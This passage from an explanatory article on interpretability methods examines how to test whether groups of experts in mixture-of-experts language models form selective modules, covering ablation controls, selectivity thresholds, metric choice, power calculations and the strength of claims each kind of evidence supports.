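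The comparison also depends on how much of the text the random groups process relative to the family. Experts with a high lift for Arabic are likely to process more Arabic tokens than random experts do, so removing them affects more of the text. A control group that processes as much Arabic but has a lower lift would show whether the effect comes from specialisation or just from the number of tokens processed. If the groups are matched only on the number of experts, blocking the control group can change almost nothing, as in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, where the randomly blocked experts would hardly ever have run.

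That paper also found that blocking the expert for time words alone had practically the same effect as blocking it together with its 99 nearest neighbours, so a group's effect can come mostly from one member. The harm from removing the Arabic family could likewise come from a few of its members. Removing smaller subsets would show whether it does.

*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) uses another control alongside random groups of equal size. For each factual question, the researchers removed the experts identified for a different question. If the model also fails to answer the original question in this case, the experts probably help with questions of that type rather than with one particular fact. This control is demanding because the same procedure selected both sets of experts.

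### Measuring harm to other abilities

Salomone and colleagues made the same kind of comparison by removing each family and measuring the loss on the other languages or skills. The table gives their main results in nats, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. The language results come from Wikipedia articles. The limit is one third of the rise in the family's own loss.

| Family | Rise in its own loss | Random band | Worst side effect | Limit | Looser rule | Strict rule |
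|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 (1.73–1.86) | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.60 | Passes | Passes |
| Spanish | 1.29 (1.23–1.36) | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.43 | Passes by 0.002 | Fails |
| Chinese | 0.63 (0.59–0.67) | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.21 | Fails | Fails |
| Maths | 0.37 (0.33–0.41) | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.12 | Passes | Fails |
| Code | 0.49 (0.39–0.61) | 0.08 | 0.17 (maths) | 0.16 | Fails by 0.009 | Fails |
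| General | 0.10 (0.05–0.16) | 0.19 | not given | 0.03 | Fails | Fails |

The looser rule uses the measured values, and three of the six families pass it. The strict rule uses bootstrap intervals, which the researchers computed by repeatedly resampling their test items and recalculating the effect. A family passes the strict rule if the lower end of the interval for its own effect is above the random band and the upper end of the interval for its worst side effect is below a third of that lower end. Only the Arabic family passes. Spanish fails because its lower end is 1.23, and a third of that is 0.41, which is less than the measured side effect.

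Both counts depend on the limit of one third, which is arbitrary. Under the looser rule, only Arabic and maths would pass with a limit of one quarter, while a limit of one half would admit code as well as Spanish. The strict rule is harsher than an ordinary 95 per cent standard because it assumes unfavourable errors in both measurements at once. An interval for the ratio of the two effects would be fairer, and maths might pass that test.

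The rule compares a family's effect on its own language with the effect of random groups, but it doesn't do the same for side effects. Removing the Spanish family raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43 nats, which is inside the random band for Arabic, so removing any 16 experts might have done as much. The harm to general reasoning from removing the maths family was also inside the random band, and the harm to maths from removing the code family was only just outside it.

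One remedy is to subtract the average effect of random groups from both numbers. The paper gives only the top of each band, but if random groups raised the loss by an average of 0.4 on both Spanish and Arabic, the Spanish family's extra effect would be 0.89 on Spanish and 0.03 on Arabic, which is highly selective. Salomone and colleagues suggest that Spanish fails because it shares experts with Arabic, although they acknowledge that they did not isolate the cause. The two families share two experts, the number expected for two random groups of 16 out of 128.

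The table doesn't show whether removing the Arabic experts harms maths or code, because it reports the worst side effect for a language family only among other languages.

### Trying another corpus and another metric

A family can pass because of the particular texts in the test, so Salomone and colleagues tested the language families on both the Wikipedia articles and short passages from FLORES-200, which exist in parallel translations. Arabic passed on both. Spanish was clearly selective on the FLORES-200 passages but right at the limit on Wikipedia.

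The choice of metric matters even more for skills. The maths family looked selective when measured by the likelihood of correct solutions, with an effect of 0.37 nats on maths and 0.08 on general reasoning. But removing it lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on a maths test and by 11 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Salomone and colleagues conclude that maths and general reasoning share machinery, and that the overlap appears only when the model has to reason to an answer.

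That explanation is plausible, but the maths test had only 25 problems, so the drop is a net loss of four correct answers. Even if the ablation made four right answers wrong and corrected none, a sign test gives a $p$-value of 0.125, which is the probability that all four changes would go the same way by chance. The accuracy results are too uncertain to overturn a conclusion based on likelihood.

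For code, the two metrics seem to measure different abilities. Without the code family of experts, the model solved as many of 60 programming problems as before, but its loss on the text of such problems rose by 1.29 nats (and by 0.62 on maths problems). The code experts help the model predict text about programming. The test leaves open whether they also help it write working programs, because 60 problems are too few to rule out a small effect. Anyone who claims to have found "the coding module" should say which ability they mean and choose a metric that measures it.

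The researchers first used a version of Command A+ with expert weights compressed to four bits, which might blur differences between experts, so they repeated the main ablations on the uncompressed model. The effect on Arabic was 1.81 nats, and Arabic was again the only family to pass the strict rule. Spanish, which had passed the looser rule by 0.002, now failed it by 0.015.

They also conclude that routing mass predicts neither importance nor selectivity, partly because masking up to 32 of the experts used most across all kinds of text lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro by only about 11 points. They give no figure for masking 32 random experts, so it is hard to say whether 11 points is surprisingly little. They say maths and Arabic, the families with the highest lift, had the strongest effects on their own tasks, but in the table above, the effect for maths is smaller than those for code, Chinese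 and Spanish.

### Running the test where the answer is known

If a procedure finds few modules, either the model has few or the procedure misses them. Testing the procedure on a model known to have modules (a positive control) helps to show which is true. Salomone and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of four models in which Bandarkar and colleagues had found no expert that specialised both in non-English languages and in maths or medicine.

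They measured the overlap between two sets of experts by dividing the number of experts in both sets by the number in at least one. In Qwen3, the average overlap was 0.60 between two languages and 0.19 between a language and a task. In Command A+, it was 0.49 between two languages and 0.40 between a language and a skill. The control shows that the method can find separate groups in routing data. But it compares only routes, and the paper reports no ablation of a Qwen3 family, so the control does not show that the ablation test would detect a module.

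Bandarkar and colleagues intervened in Qwen3 and two other models by promoting the middle-layer experts that each model used for maths in English. Each model's average accuracy on maths problems in ten other languages rose, by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. This is evidence that these experts affect maths answers, but not that removing them would leave other abilities intact.

A model built with a known structure makes a better control. Shi and colleagues tested their method on two small transformers compiled from programs, so the correct circuits were known in advance. Both circuits passed all three of the method's strictest tests, but none of the four circuits that researchers discovered in trained models passed all three.

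The research institute Ai2 has trained a suitable pair of MoE models, each with 128 experts, of which eight are active. One of them, EMO, is designed to develop modules, and it performs a task nearly as well with only 12.5 per cent of its experts as with all of them. The other has the same architecture and training data but performs much worse with only a subset of its experts. Finding many more modules in EMO than in the other model would be good evidence that the procedure works.

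Salomone and colleagues acknowledge that they had no negative control, a case in which there is nothing to find. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one for a different problem. Researchers compare two samples from the same model and should find no difference. For modules, a researcher could shuffle the texts' labels, so that those labeled "Arabic" are a random mixture, and repeat the whole procedure. Any family that passed would be a false alarm. The untrained router in Javadov's study served a similar purpose for depth routing.

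### How many tokens a test needs

Researchers can decide how many tokens to use before running the experiment. The best test of whether removing expert X does more harm than removing expert Y is a paired one, which removes each in turn at the same token and records the difference between the two rises in loss. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that, in comparisons between models, pairing removes much of the noise caused by some items being harder than others.

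Let $\delta$ be the true average difference and $s$ the standard deviation of the differences, so that the effect size is $d = \delta / s$. With $n$ independent tokens, the standard error of the average is $s/\sqrt{n}$. The measured average has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant at the 5 per cent level. If the true average lies another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line, four experiments in five will cross it, which is called 80 per cent power. This requires

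$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \left(\frac{2.8}{d}\right)^2 .$$

Detecting an effect of $d = 0.2$ takes about 196 tokens, and detecting one of 0.1 takes 784. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* rounds the square of 2.8 up to 8, which gives 200 and 800.

These numbers are for a single comparison. With 200 tokens, the intervals in the expert audit by Engmann and colleagues extended about 0.14 on either side of the measured $d$. At the audit's stricter threshold of 0.0025, which corrects for many comparisons, 3.02 replaces 1.96 in the formula, and the required number of tokens rises to about 370 for $d = 0.2$ and 1,490 for $d = 0.1$. Some corrections require fewer tokens, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies them to every comparison in an experiment, not only the ones someone chose to report.

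Tokens from the same passage are not independent either. If a passage is about football, the sports experts may matter for every token in it, so 100 of its tokens provide much less information than 100 tokens from separate texts. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test, which would take about nine times as much data to offset. Taking a few tokens from each of many passages is often easier.

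The formula also needs a value for $d$, and a small pilot study is a poor source for it. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, advise taking the expected effect from outside evidence, because a study's own estimate can be too large. If a pilot suggests an effect of 0.2 but the true effect is 0.1, an experiment with 196 tokens will find it only about 29 per cent of the time.

### The strongest sentence that each kind of evidence permits

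Some claims about routing can be tested without an ablation. For example, counting the tokens sent to each expert shows whether a router spreads them evenly. *929 MoE*, a public log of training experiments, uses routing data this way to compare models trained with and without a load-balancing rule. The rule produced an almost even load in every layer except the first. Bandarkar and colleagues noticed that the first layer of Phi-3.5-MoE sends text in every language to the same few experts, and suspected poor load balancing.

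Routing counts can also identify dead experts, which the router never chooses. If an expert did not run on a text, zeroing its output would change nothing on that text. For new text of the same kind, Columbia University gives this rule: if an event has not occurred in $n$ independent trials, its rate is below $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. An expert that received none of a million tokens would therefore probably receive fewer than three in the next million. That limit would be somewhat higher if the tokens came from only a few documents.

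Researchers sometimes make causal claims that routing data alone can't support. *RA-MoE* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model uses many of the same experts for maths problems in English, Chinese and Spanish, and that these experts receive nearly equal routing mass in the three languages (0.184, 0.183 and 0.175). The paper calls this "mechanistic evidence", but the figures measure how similarly the model routes the three languages, not how the experts affect the answer.

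*The Expert Strikes Back* goes further by using direct logit attribution, which calculates how much an expert's output adds directly to the score of a particular word. In most test cases, an expert labelled for a job was among the top eight contributors to the word it should promote. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so any active expert that adds to the word's score will be in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the labelled expert did not run in 80 per cent of cases. The calculation is exact for the direct path to the output, but it leaves out what later layers do with the expert's output and how the model would respond if that output were removed.

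| Evidence | Strongest sentence it permits |
|---|---|
| Token counts for every expert | "The router spreads these texts evenly over the experts." |
| An expert receives no tokens in a large sample | "Zeroing this expert's output would change nothing on these texts, and it will rarely run on similar ones." |
| Some experts receive more routing mass on Arabic than on other text | "The router favours these experts for Arabic, so they are worth testing." |
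| Direct logit attribution | "This expert's output directly raised the score of this word on these prompts." |
| Ablation without a control group | "The model predicts Arabic worse without these experts." |
| More harm than from random groups of equal size and routing load | "These experts matter more for Arabic than comparable experts do." |
| The same, with little harm to other languages, on two corpora | "The model relies on these experts much more for Arabic than for the other languages tested." |
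| A narrow interval around zero, with tests for backups | "The model does not need these experts for the texts tested." |
| Patching that changes the answer as predicted, with tests of what the experts respond to | "These experts carry this information, and the model uses it in this way." |
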